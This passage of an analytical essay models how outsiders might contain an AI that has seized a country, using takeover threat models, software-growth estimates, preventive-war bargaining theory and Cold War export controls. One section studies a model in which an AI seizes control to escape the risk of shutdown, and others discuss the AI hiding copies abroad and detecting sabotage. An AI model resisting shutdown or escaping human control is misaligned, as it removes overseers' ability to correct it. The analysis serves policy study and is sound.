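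Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. This factor is about 0.89 when *r* is 1.2 and about 1.19 when *r* is 0.8.

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, put it at about 1.4 for image-recognition software and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing in 2025 for the research group Forethought, gave a central estimate of 1.2 for AI in general, with a range from 0.4, at which progress would die away quickly, to 3.6, at which it would explode. The question was still open in July 2026, when Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham summarised a new model of it for the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

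The main reason to expect a lower *r* in an enclave is that AI researchers have to run experiments, and experiments need compute. Researchers at Epoch AI have raised this objection. In the past, laboratories bought more computers while they hired more people, so an estimate that counts only the people attributes to them some of the progress that came from the computers. In the enclave, the number of AI researchers could multiply while the chips for their experiments stayed the same. This would be the reverse of the Soviet problem, which was too many machines for the available workers.

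The effect could be large. If doubling the number of AI researchers without adding compute for experiments makes research only 41% faster (a factor of √2), each doubling of software efficiency takes about 26% longer than the last, even with an *r* of 1.2.

Davidson and others at Forethought accept that this slows progress but doubt that it stops it. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer of them. But the most informative experiments may be those on the largest models, which an enclave with 1% of the world's compute could seldom run. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute. One version of their model implied that they could do so easily, while a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that they could hardly do so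 at all.

### From 100 to 1

Now let both sides improve. Start with a lead of 100 to 1, and suppose that the enclave doubles its software efficiency every 4 months while the outside doubles its own every 12. If neither side adds chips, the enclave draws level after *t* months, where

2^(t/4) = 100 × 2^(t/12).

If the enclave's software efficiency doubles every 4 months and the outside's every 12, the enclave closes a 100-to-1 gap in about 40 months. By then its software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, and the outside's about 10 times. If the rates are swapped, the outside's lead grows to about 10,000 to 1 over the same period.

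With the faster enclave, the outsiders would be in trouble long before parity, because their lead halves every six months. It would fall below 60 to 1, roughly the lead Barak had in mind, in less than five months. If the outsiders spent only 5% of their compute on defence, the enclave's total compute would exceed that share after about 14 months. A lead that shrinks this fast also gives the outsiders a reason to attack while they still have it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein treats this danger as a commitment problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

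The 40-month figure assumes that the enclave keeps up its initial pace, which it would do only if *r* were 1. The next table assumes that the outside keeps doubling every 12 months and that the enclave's first doubling takes 4 months. It leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

| *r* in the enclave | Each doubling compared with the last | What happens to a lead of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
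| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Gone after about 23 months |
| 1.0 | The same | Gone after about 40 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Falls to about 14 to 1 after four years, then widens |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | Falls to about 50 to 1 after 13 months, then widens |

The lead disappears if *r* is 1.0 and survives if it is 0.8, but nobody can measure *r* that precisely. A shortage of compute for experiments would matter as much. With an *r* of 1.2 and the √2 assumption above, the lead would fall to about 20 to 1 after three years and then recover.

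Even the favourable rows contain some bad years. A government that saw its lead fall from 100:1 to 14:1 over four years would not know that the trend was about to turn, and might give up on containment shortly before it began to work. A Western planner in 1970 likewise could not see that Soviet growth was about to slow.

### Which side would be faster

Compute alone suggests that the outside would advance faster. Suppose the enclave puts 90% of its 1 unit of compute into AI research and the outsiders put in 10% of their 99. The outsiders then do 11 times as much research. Much of that research will be duplicated, so suppose that research speed rises only with the square root of the amount. The outsiders still advance about 3.3 times as fast, which is close to the case where the outside doubles every 4 months and the enclave every 12. To be three times as fast as the outside, the enclave would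 need some other advantage that multiplied its relative speed by about ten.

The rogue AI could get part of this by starting with a better model, which is plausible if it was the most capable AI anywhere, but less so if closely related models run in data centres outside. It could get more by doing without human researchers, saving the time they take to choose projects, review code and approve changes. But this helps only if the AI's own judgement is good enough; otherwise, having human researchers gives the outsiders an advantage.

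The enclave could also read what the outsiders publish while publishing nothing itself. If every improvement made outside reached the enclave within a few months, the outsiders' lead could never widen much. The case where it grows to 10,000 to 1 therefore assumes that the outsiders keep most of their research secret.

Past progress in AI training suggests how much an isolated enclave might lose. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of publicly known model designs and public collections of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency doubled about every 13 months. With the design gains alone, it would have doubled about every 38 months.

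An enclave that could no longer collect new data might therefore advance at about a third of the usual pace. That estimate is probably too low, because much of the improvement in data came from better filtering of text, which an AI could do itself, and it could copy the public collections before anyone cut its network connection. Patel and Han also studied only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only at a far smaller scale than commercial systems.

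### The pace of AI research in late 2026

All this depends on how much AI research an AI can do by itself. The evidence that OpenAI and METR published in the autumn of 2026 is mixed.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated tasks that agents finished unaided rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited humans with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent helped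 produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. That weakness would matter in an enclave, where improving inference code would be one way for an AI to get more from a fixed stock of chips. An agent of October 2026, left alone with 1% of the world's compute, would probably make slow progress. But the share of longer tasks that agents could finish had more than doubled in seven months, and an AI able to seize a country would presumably be better at research than these agents.

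METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated that its models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; see Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included all developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

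The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong gives a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI agents. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. Each company has had one speed-up of about the same size, so Anthropic's may have had the same cause and come later.

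The disagreement matters because a new training method raises the pace of progress once, whereas an *r* above 1 would keep raising it. A single year of faster progress fits both explanations. Another speed-up at Anthropic in 2027, without a new method to explain it, would support Mowshowitz's explanation.

In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

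This looks like the effect of an *r* above 1, but there is an ordinary explanation. According to the LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and solving the problem let it benefit from two years of human research at once and use compute it previously couldn't. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Gw's explanation seems at least as likely as a feedback loop.

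Anthropic's contributors also merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but this does not mean they make eight times as much progress. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the figure implies each researcher is more than twice as productive, but much less than eight times as productive.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved while the companies' data centres grew, so their results are weak evidence of what better software alone could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Some of the recent gains came from using more compute each time a model answers a question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found no acceleration on one of them, a set of programming problems that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training may not have prepared models for such tight limits, and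 an enclave short of chips would have to work under tight limits all the time.

The figures also describe the containing side. If AI speeds up research, it does so for the outsiders too, and they have most of the chips. Suppose the outside's doubling time fell by METR's factor of 1.9, from 12 months to a little over 6. An enclave that doubled every 4 months would then need about 72 months to catch up instead of 40.

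But the outsiders might choose not to go that fast. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits, but agreed with the aim of avoiding self-improvement without human oversight. A rogue AI would not be part of any such agreement. The enclave could catch up if the outsiders kept to their limits, but dropping the limits to stay ahead would mean racing to build AIs that the outsiders did not yet know how to control.

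## Striking early or containing: the problem of a rival that grows

One response to a shrinking lead is to race, and another is to attack the enclave while the lead lasts. Containment means repeatedly deciding against that attack as the rival grows. American leaders seriously considered attacking the Soviet Union in the decade after 1945 and North Korea in 1994, but decided against it both times.

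### A lead that was running out

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its planners knew the monopoly would end, and some wanted to act before it did. Gian Gentile, a military historian who studied American planning from 1945 to 1950, found that the idea of preventive war became widespread. It clashed with the American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who favoured it often spoke cryptically. But in August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech.

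The idea also had civilian supporters. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. *Historical Trends on Preemption* lists both Winston Churchill and Russell among those who expressed the logic of such a war.

One obstacle to striking early was that the American nuclear lead was hard to use. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A year later the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, but Nitze's group still doubted that using them would make the Soviet Union surrender. The American advantage was most lopsided when the arsenal was too small to win a war. A 99-to-1 lead in compute might have the same weakness,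 because it would be greatest at the start, before anyone outside had worked out how to use it to attack successfully.

Nitze's group rejected preventive war in April 1950, but it still wanted to change the status quo. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined this period in "A 'Wasting Asset'", a title that refers to the fading American nuclear lead. Drawing on that article, he argues in *Making Grand Strategy* (1999) that NSC 68 was a plan to push the Soviet Union back. The drafters wanted a military lead so large that Moscow would have to retreat without a shot being fired, and Nitze accepted a higher risk of general war to get it. But rearmament took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office.

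President Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in 1953, was ambivalent. That summer, as advisers presented him with options, he noted that global war as a defence of freedom was "almost" a contradiction in terms. Yet when the State Department wanted a paragraph flatly banning aggressive military action against Soviet-bloc territory, he asked for it to be removed. Trachtenberg thinks the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy by the end of 1954. A later National Security Council report, from a time of rough nuclear parity, called preventive war "not an acceptable course" for the United States or its major allies. By then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the United States lost little by ruling it out.

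Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. Bunk's *How America Shed the Taboo Against Preventive War* (2017) says Eisenhower would have been shocked that his country would consider attacking North Korea. Trachtenberg came to think that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realised, and admitted that the evidence had changed his mind. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), the political scientist Richard Betts praises that admission but finds Trachtenberg a little too sympathetic to preventive war. Betts also wants a sharper distinction between preventive war and pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack and which he considers easier to justify. Gentile's observation about cryptic language helps reconcile Bunk's account with Trachtenberg's. A taboo would have kept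 leaders from writing down that they were considering preventive war, so the written record probably understates how many of them did.

The question came up again in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### The reactor at Yongbyon

In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from a reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained plutonium, which the North could extract for bombs. President Clinton's administration considered destroying the complex with cruise missiles. William Perry, then secretary of defence, later wrote in a memoir quoted in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* that letting the North build an arsenal was the "disastrous option", while stopping it was only "unpalatable", though it risked a destructive conventional war.

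Administration officials believed American and South Korean forces would "undoubtedly win" such a war, according to declassified documents described in OODA Loop's *US foresaw a costly victory in war with North Korea — in 1994* (2017). But the Pentagon estimated that about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military personnel would be killed or wounded in the first three months, according to Newser's *Pentagon in 1994* (2017). Those figures exclude civilians and North Koreans. South Korea's defence minister told Perry that April that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", in a conversation published by the National Security Archive (2014). Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and headed off the conflict, and the two governments signed an agreement that autumn.

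Officials also had to weigh the danger of waiting. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve*, written during the crisis, warned that a larger reactor at Yongbyon might be fully operating within a year and make plutonium for about six bombs annually. At that rate the North could have made about 180 bombs by now, roughly three times the number of warheads SIPRI thinks it has assembled. North Korea never finished the reactor because the 1994 agreement halted construction. The forecast was reasonable, but it assumed that nobody would intervene, and officials had options other than striking or doing nothing.

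North Korea had some protection from attack before it had a bomb. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane, and the Pentagon drew up responses that ranged from limited strikes to nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, planners warned President Nixon that anything short of a massive attack on the North's military risked a wider war, and he held back. Waiting left later governments with a harder choice, because an attack would still have brought heavy losses in 1994 and heavier ones after the North's first nuclear test in 2006.

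### Why a deal normally beats a war

Political scientists explain such choices with the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995 and Robert Powell developed in a 2006 article. The model treats war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides should prefer to divide the prize peacefully in proportion to their chances of winning.

Goldstein gives an example in which each side has a 50% chance of victory and war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war, so either side would rather have 41% in peace. Any division that gives both sides more than 40% beats fighting. (Goldstein's formula for the range of possible deals contains a slip: its upper limit is the other side's expected gain from war, when it should be what remains after the other side has received that much.)

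A deal becomes impossible if the sides disagree enough about who would win. Suppose each is 70% sure of victory, and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division can give both 56%. In this example, peace fails once each side's confidence passes 62.5%. Fighting would eventually show that at least one side was wrong, but only after the damage was done.

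Peace can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war but know that the odds will change. The other side knows that the growing side will be able to demand more later, whatever it promises now. This commitment problem is the more serious one for containment because better intelligence does not solve it.

### The condition for a preventive war

A simple mathematical model shows how large a shift in power must be to cause a war. Two sides contest something worth 1 in every period, such as control of the world's resources. The declining side would win a war now with probability *p*, but from the next period on, its chance would fall to *q*. A war settles the matter for good and reduces each side's payoff by a share *c* of the stakes in every period. Both sides value the next period at *d* times the present one, where *d* is below 1.

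If the declining side attacks now, it can expect *p* − *c* in every period, which is worth

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

If it waits, the most it can receive in the present period is everything, or 1. After that the rising side makes the offers, and gives it just enough to make war pointless, which is *q* − *c* per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*(*q* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

Attacking is better if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives the condition

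*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

If *p* = 0.9, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12. If the declining side's chance is about to fall to 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.45, and it attacks because war is worth 7 to it and waiting is worth 3.7. If its chance is about to fall only to 0.88, the left-hand side is 0.108, and it waits because waiting is worth 7.12 and war is still worth 7.

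With these numbers, the dividing line is at a *q* of about 0.87. A side with a 90% chance of winning a war today will start one rather than let that chance fall to 86%. The next table shows how the dividing line moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | The declining side attacks if its later chance is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 87% |
| War costs twice as much (*c* = 0.4) | 84% |
| Both sides are more patient (*d* = 0.99) | 90% |
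| The sides later split the savings from peace equally | 67% |

Doubling the losses from war makes little difference because it also weakens the declining side's position later, when its only bargaining power is the threat to fight. The assumption about who makes the offers matters much more. If the declining side could count on getting half of what peace saves, it would tolerate a far larger loss of power.

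The formula holds only if *q* is at least *c*. If a later war would cost the declining side more than it could expect to gain, nobody would believe its threat to fight, and it could expect nothing after the first period. It would then attack now only if *p* − *c* exceeded 1 − *d*. If *p* and *d* are both 0.9, a war cost above 0.8 rules out an attack, no matter how far the odds are about to fall.

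The model also assumes that both sides know all these numbers, that war has a clear winner who takes everything, and that only war can stop the shift. Containment depends on the last assumption being wrong, since it tries to keep *q* close to *p* by closing the border or speeding up progress outside. The estimates of *r* in the previous section therefore matter here too. Under the model, waiting is reasonable if growth in the enclave would fade by itself, but an early attack makes more sense if growth would speed up.

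The pace of the shift matters as well as its size. In this model, a fall from 90% to 50% in one period causes a war, but the same fall spread over twenty periods, two points at a time, never does, because in each period the rising side can give up enough to make waiting worthwhile. Goldstein cites a paper by Fearon with a similar result, that rational parties may be able to bargain through a continuous shift. Under such a peace, people facing an AI that kept growing would never have sufficient reason to fight in any single year, and could still end up unable to win.

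North Korea fits the model imperfectly. Its chance of winning a war has hardly improved since 1994, but the cost of defeating it has risen greatly. In the model, a rise in the later cost of war has the same effect as a fall in the later odds of winning, because only the odds minus the cost matter. If *p* and *q*, the odds of winning now and later, are both 0.9, a rise in *c* from 0.2 now to 0.6 later makes an attack now as attractive as a fall in *q* to 0.5 would. With those numbers, the model implies that the United States should have struck in 1994.

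There are two likely reasons why it did not. War would already have been very destructive, at least for South Korea, which would have suffered most of the harm. And in the model, a stronger rival takes everything its new strength allows, whereas North Korea has gained security from its warheads but little control over anyone else. A government that waited to attack an AI would be betting that the AI would be similarly limited.

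### Misjudged odds and sudden growth

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflicts between humans and AI systems of roughly human power, and expects that these conflicts could lead to war in either of the two ways the model describes.

His argument about the odds of victory starts from how little anyone could know about them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a probability of winning a war. There has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, the fighting might be largely digital, and some familiar weapons would not work against one side. The AI's plans would result from a training process that its designers do not fully understand, and it might behave unexpectedly in circumstances its training did not cover.

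Uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal, since both sides might be uncertain in the same way and estimate similar odds of winning. Goldstein adds reasons why they would disagree. An AI might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Humans might also refuse to see an AI as an opponent and put their own chance of victory at 100%. And both sides have a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when neither has reliable information.

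An enclave would make this ignorance one-sided, because its AI could read what open societies publish while revealing nothing itself. It might know that outsiders would lose a war but be unable to convince them without giving away its methods.

Goldstein argues that power could shift because models improve regularly with more data and compute, abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems may improve themselves. The enclave would lack extra compute, so self-improvement would be the main concern. He draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that leaders treat the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far it will go. A fast rise also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or make terms. Levy's examples of sudden shifts that raised the chance of war include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked Russia, and Iraq's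 nuclear programme, which Israel bombed in 1981.

Levy also thought the motive for preventive war was much weaker when the rising side was unlikely to overtake the stronger side. This applies to many of the scenarios in the previous section, in which an enclave closes part of the gap and then falls behind again. But leaders would have to decide while the gap was still closing, before they could tell whether the enclave would overtake them.

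Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, particularly by stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. Outsiders could not enforce this in an enclave without access to its computers. A bargain over self-improvement would also be unstable, in Goldstein's view, because self-improvement is a source of power, and any compromise that allowed some of it would allow some shift in power.

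He limits the argument to a wide middle range of AI strength. As one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger, it loses less by fighting and has less reason to make a deal. People do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. If the AI in an enclave were weak enough, outsiders could remove it with little loss, and if it became strong enough, it would have no need to settle with them. Containment makes sense only between those points, and a fast-growing AI might not stay between them for long.

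### When the AI is the one with reason to strike

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that can either cooperate with humans or seize control. The AI earns the same reward in every period that it keeps running. While it cooperates, there is a fixed probability in each period that humans will shut it down. Seizing control carries a one-time penalty, but in the model it always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

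In the model, the AI seizes control if the safety it gains is worth more than what it loses by doing so. Suppose it values each period at 99% of the one before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods of reward, and successful confrontation is worth 99 before subtracting the AI's losses. Such an AI would give up as much as about 49 periods of reward to be rid of human control. If it instead valued each period at 90% of the one before and faced a 10% risk, it would give up less than 4. These results follow from the model's assumptions.

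Saklakov then adds a government that chooses whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, and concludes that no stable peace exists unless the AI would lose by fighting. The argument does not quite prove this:

- If the AI would neither gain nor lose by fighting, mutual trust can still be an equilibrium, since neither side would do better by changing course.
- If the AI would clearly gain, peace does fail, but mutual attack is an equilibrium only if fighting back is no worse for the AI than accepting shutdown. Otherwise the two sides have no stable pair of fixed choices, and each has a reason to keep the other guessing.
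- The AI faces a risk of shutdown even from a government that has chosen to trust it. If trust meant no risk at all, the AI would gain nothing by fighting.

Containment in effect offers the AI survival within its borders. An AI that fully believed the offer would have no defensive reason to attack. But the offer would be hard to believe, because the outsiders have a commitment problem too. If they pulled ahead, they could remove the enclave more easily later, and a promise made now would not stop them. An AI that expected this would have its own preventive motive to strike early.

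It is also wrong to assume that an AI enclave with 1% of the world's compute would always succeed in a takeover. If a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing, then with a 99% valuation, a 1% shutdown risk and no other losses, it would need about a 51% chance of success before trying. If the shutdown risk fell to 0.1%, it would need about 92%. So a credible policy of leaving the enclave alone would make the AI more cautious, while visible preparations for a strike would make it less cautious. But the calculation covers only an AI that wants to keep what it has. An AI that wanted the rest of the world's resources could have reason to attack even if nobody threatened it.

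### What would hold back a strike on an enclave

The outsiders would have at least one advantage over Perry and Clinton. An AI depends on data centres and power stations, which are large and easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction. The example country might therefore stay vulnerable for some years, whereas North Korea could have begun shelling Seoul as soon as a war started.

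The most obvious reason for restraint is the danger to the inhabitants. Goldstein notes that data centres may stand inside cities, so an attack on the AI could kill many people nearby. Strikes on the power stations would spare the cities at first, but would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and refrigeration. If the enclave had several million inhabitants, the deaths might reach the scale of the Pentagon's estimates for Korea. Those people would have chosen neither the AI nor the war, and many outsiders would have relatives among them.

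Retaliation is harder to assess because outsiders would not know how the AI could retaliate. But in the model, fear of retaliation supports waiting only if the retaliation would not get worse over time. If an AI could black out one foreign city today and fifty in two years, outsiders would have a reason to strike now, unless a blackout in one city was already more damage than they could accept.

The chance that copies of the AI exist elsewhere is a weaker argument against striking now than it first seems, because a copy hidden today would probably still be hidden next year and would spoil a later attack as well. Suppose an attack has a 95% chance of destroying everything in the enclave, but there is a 30% chance that a copy is running abroad. The chance of eliminating the AI is then only 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. With a *d* of 0.9 and a *c* of 0.2 as before, and no copies, the outsiders would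 attack now if their later chance of destroying the enclave were below 92%. With the possible copies included in both years, that threshold falls only to 87%.

So copies are a good reason to wait only if the outsiders use the time to find them. A government that postponed a strike to search rented servers, and found most of the copies there, could be in a stronger position a year later. If it could not search effectively, the enclave would grow, the copies might multiply, and waiting would have gained it nothing. Similarly, waiting would reduce the harm from a later war only if the outsiders used the time to strengthen their defences, for example by preparing power grids and vaccines.

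### What waiting costs the people inside

The bargaining model includes only the gains and losses of the two sides, so it leaves out the whole population of an enclave, who belong to neither.

Cold War containment left many people in a similar position. Trachtenberg writes that the United States would have been delighted to see Eastern Europe free but had no intention of risking war to liberate it, and in practice respected the region as a Soviet sphere. When Hungarians rose against Soviet control in 1956, the United States did not intervene. That restraint may well have prevented a much larger war, but Soviet troops killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 others fled.

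In Korea, too, outsiders often discussed the people inside in terms of the outsiders' own safety. American officials in the late 1990s worried that a "starving North Korea" could lead to dangerous chaos, according to the National Security Archive's *Perry*. They sent food, but they also had to consider what a desperate government might do. Isolation weakens a regime partly by making its subjects poorer, and a regime can usually shift the losses onto the people with the least influence.

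As the AI came to need the inhabitants' labour less, it would have a weaker reason to keep them alive, so the danger to them could grow even while the containment looked successful from outside.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that the enclave has 5 million inhabitants, that a strike would kill 10% of them, or 500,000, and that each year of waiting carries a 2% chance that the AI kills everyone inside or lets them die. The expected deaths from waiting would reach about 480,000 after five years and 1.7 million after twenty. A government that cared only about the inhabitants would therefore wait if it expected to free them within about five years, and strike if it expected a stalemate of decades. If the annual risk were only 0.2%, waiting would be better for the inhabitants even over twenty years.

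Nobody could know that yearly risk, and a government that did not want to fight would be tempted to assume it was low. The government could ask the inhabitants what they wanted if the AI let them speak freely, but it could not be sure the answers were their own. Offering refuge to anyone the AI allowed to leave would be more practical. The AI might let few people go, since they would be its workers and its protection against attack.

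### Sabotage as an alternative to war

Hendrycks and colleagues propose acting earlier, before a project can produce an AI nobody controls. They think any state that comes close to dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable its AI project, because the rivals would be in danger whether the state kept control of the AI or lost it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

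The attacks would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, then covertly corrupt its training data or model weights, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centres, and in an extreme case threaten other targets. To keep this from turning into general war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

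In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr repeats and extends a critique he wrote with two colleagues. He argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might block the attack. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

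Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment that gives one country absolute control. He therefore proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, keep roughly level, and make their societies harder to damage. In the model above, a gradual shift is less likely to cause a war than a sudden one, which partly supports his view, though less so if AI speeds up its own development.

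The danger extends beyond relations between the two leading powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AI as capable as the best humans, especially if competitors cannot credibly promise not to dominate one another. A coalition that raced to stay ahead of an enclave would run this risk among its own members. The member in the lead might come to look more dangerous to the others than the AI they were containing.

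Mazarr's objections are weaker against an enclave than against China. The example country might have no nuclear weapons and a dozen large data centres rather than hundreds of targets. An AI's seizure of a country would also be a far clearer threshold than a rival laboratory's progress toward some level of ability. Covert sabotage might even fit within containment, since it could slow the enclave's research without open war. But the AI might be better at detecting sabotage than any human government, and might treat it as the start of an attack.

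But a government that chose containment would already have let the clearest threshold pass. It would then be watching for gradual changes, such as faster research or a first locally made chip, each only slightly worse than the one it had accepted before. Mazarr's objection about thresholds would apply to the enclave as well.

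## Closing the border to chips, money and code

Outsiders who decide not to attack an AI-held enclave still have to keep it from growing and keep the AI from escaping. These jobs were mostly separate in the Cold War, when export controls restricted what the Soviet Union could buy and armies and alliances limited its expansion. With an AI they would overlap, because a cable that brings in money and research results could also carry out a copy of the AI.

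### What the embargo on the Soviet bloc achieved

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Its members kept common lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). After China entered the Korean War, a sister committee applied stricter rules to China until CoCom absorbed that committee in 1957 (Jamestown Foundation, *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*). CoCom worked by informal consensus and could not force anyone to refuse a sale. Critics complained that its members enforced the lists weakly and unevenly, according to GlyphSignal's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*.

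How much the embargo achieved is unclear. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, Merton reviewed what American officials and economists wrote about it and found little hard evidence. The CIA usually doubted that the controls worked, because allies often did not join them and Moscow could find substitutes within its own bloc. In 1986 the agency estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one, but it said export controls were only "possibly" a cause and blamed Soviet management more.

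The Soviet Union was also bad at using the technology it did get. Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that many stood idle and that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, which draws on Soviet archives, reports that internal competition also kept restricted computers from reaching the people who could have made the most of them.

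In the most notorious leak, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with just $17 million of computer-controlled machine tools in the early 1980s. The Soviets used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Some Americans put the damage at $30 billion, but Merton points out that this figure rested mainly on the exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines.

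A panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded in the 1980s that nobody could calculate the costs and benefits of the export controls precisely. It still found the case for them compelling, and considered agreement among allies essential to keeping technology from the Soviet Union or substantially delaying its acquisition. The panel had unusually good evidence about the Soviet side, because in 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell had shown the West how the Soviet Union planned, organised and financed its technology collection. The outsiders are unlikely to have such an informer inside an AI.

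A well-run enclave would waste much less than the Soviet Union did, so an embargo would have to stop more of the traffic to have the same effect. But advanced AI chips come from far fewer places than machine tools did. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them and depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hendrycks and colleagues make nonproliferation, which includes keeping such chips away from rogue actors, one of the three parts of their strategy for superintelligence.

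### How North Korea gets round its sanctions

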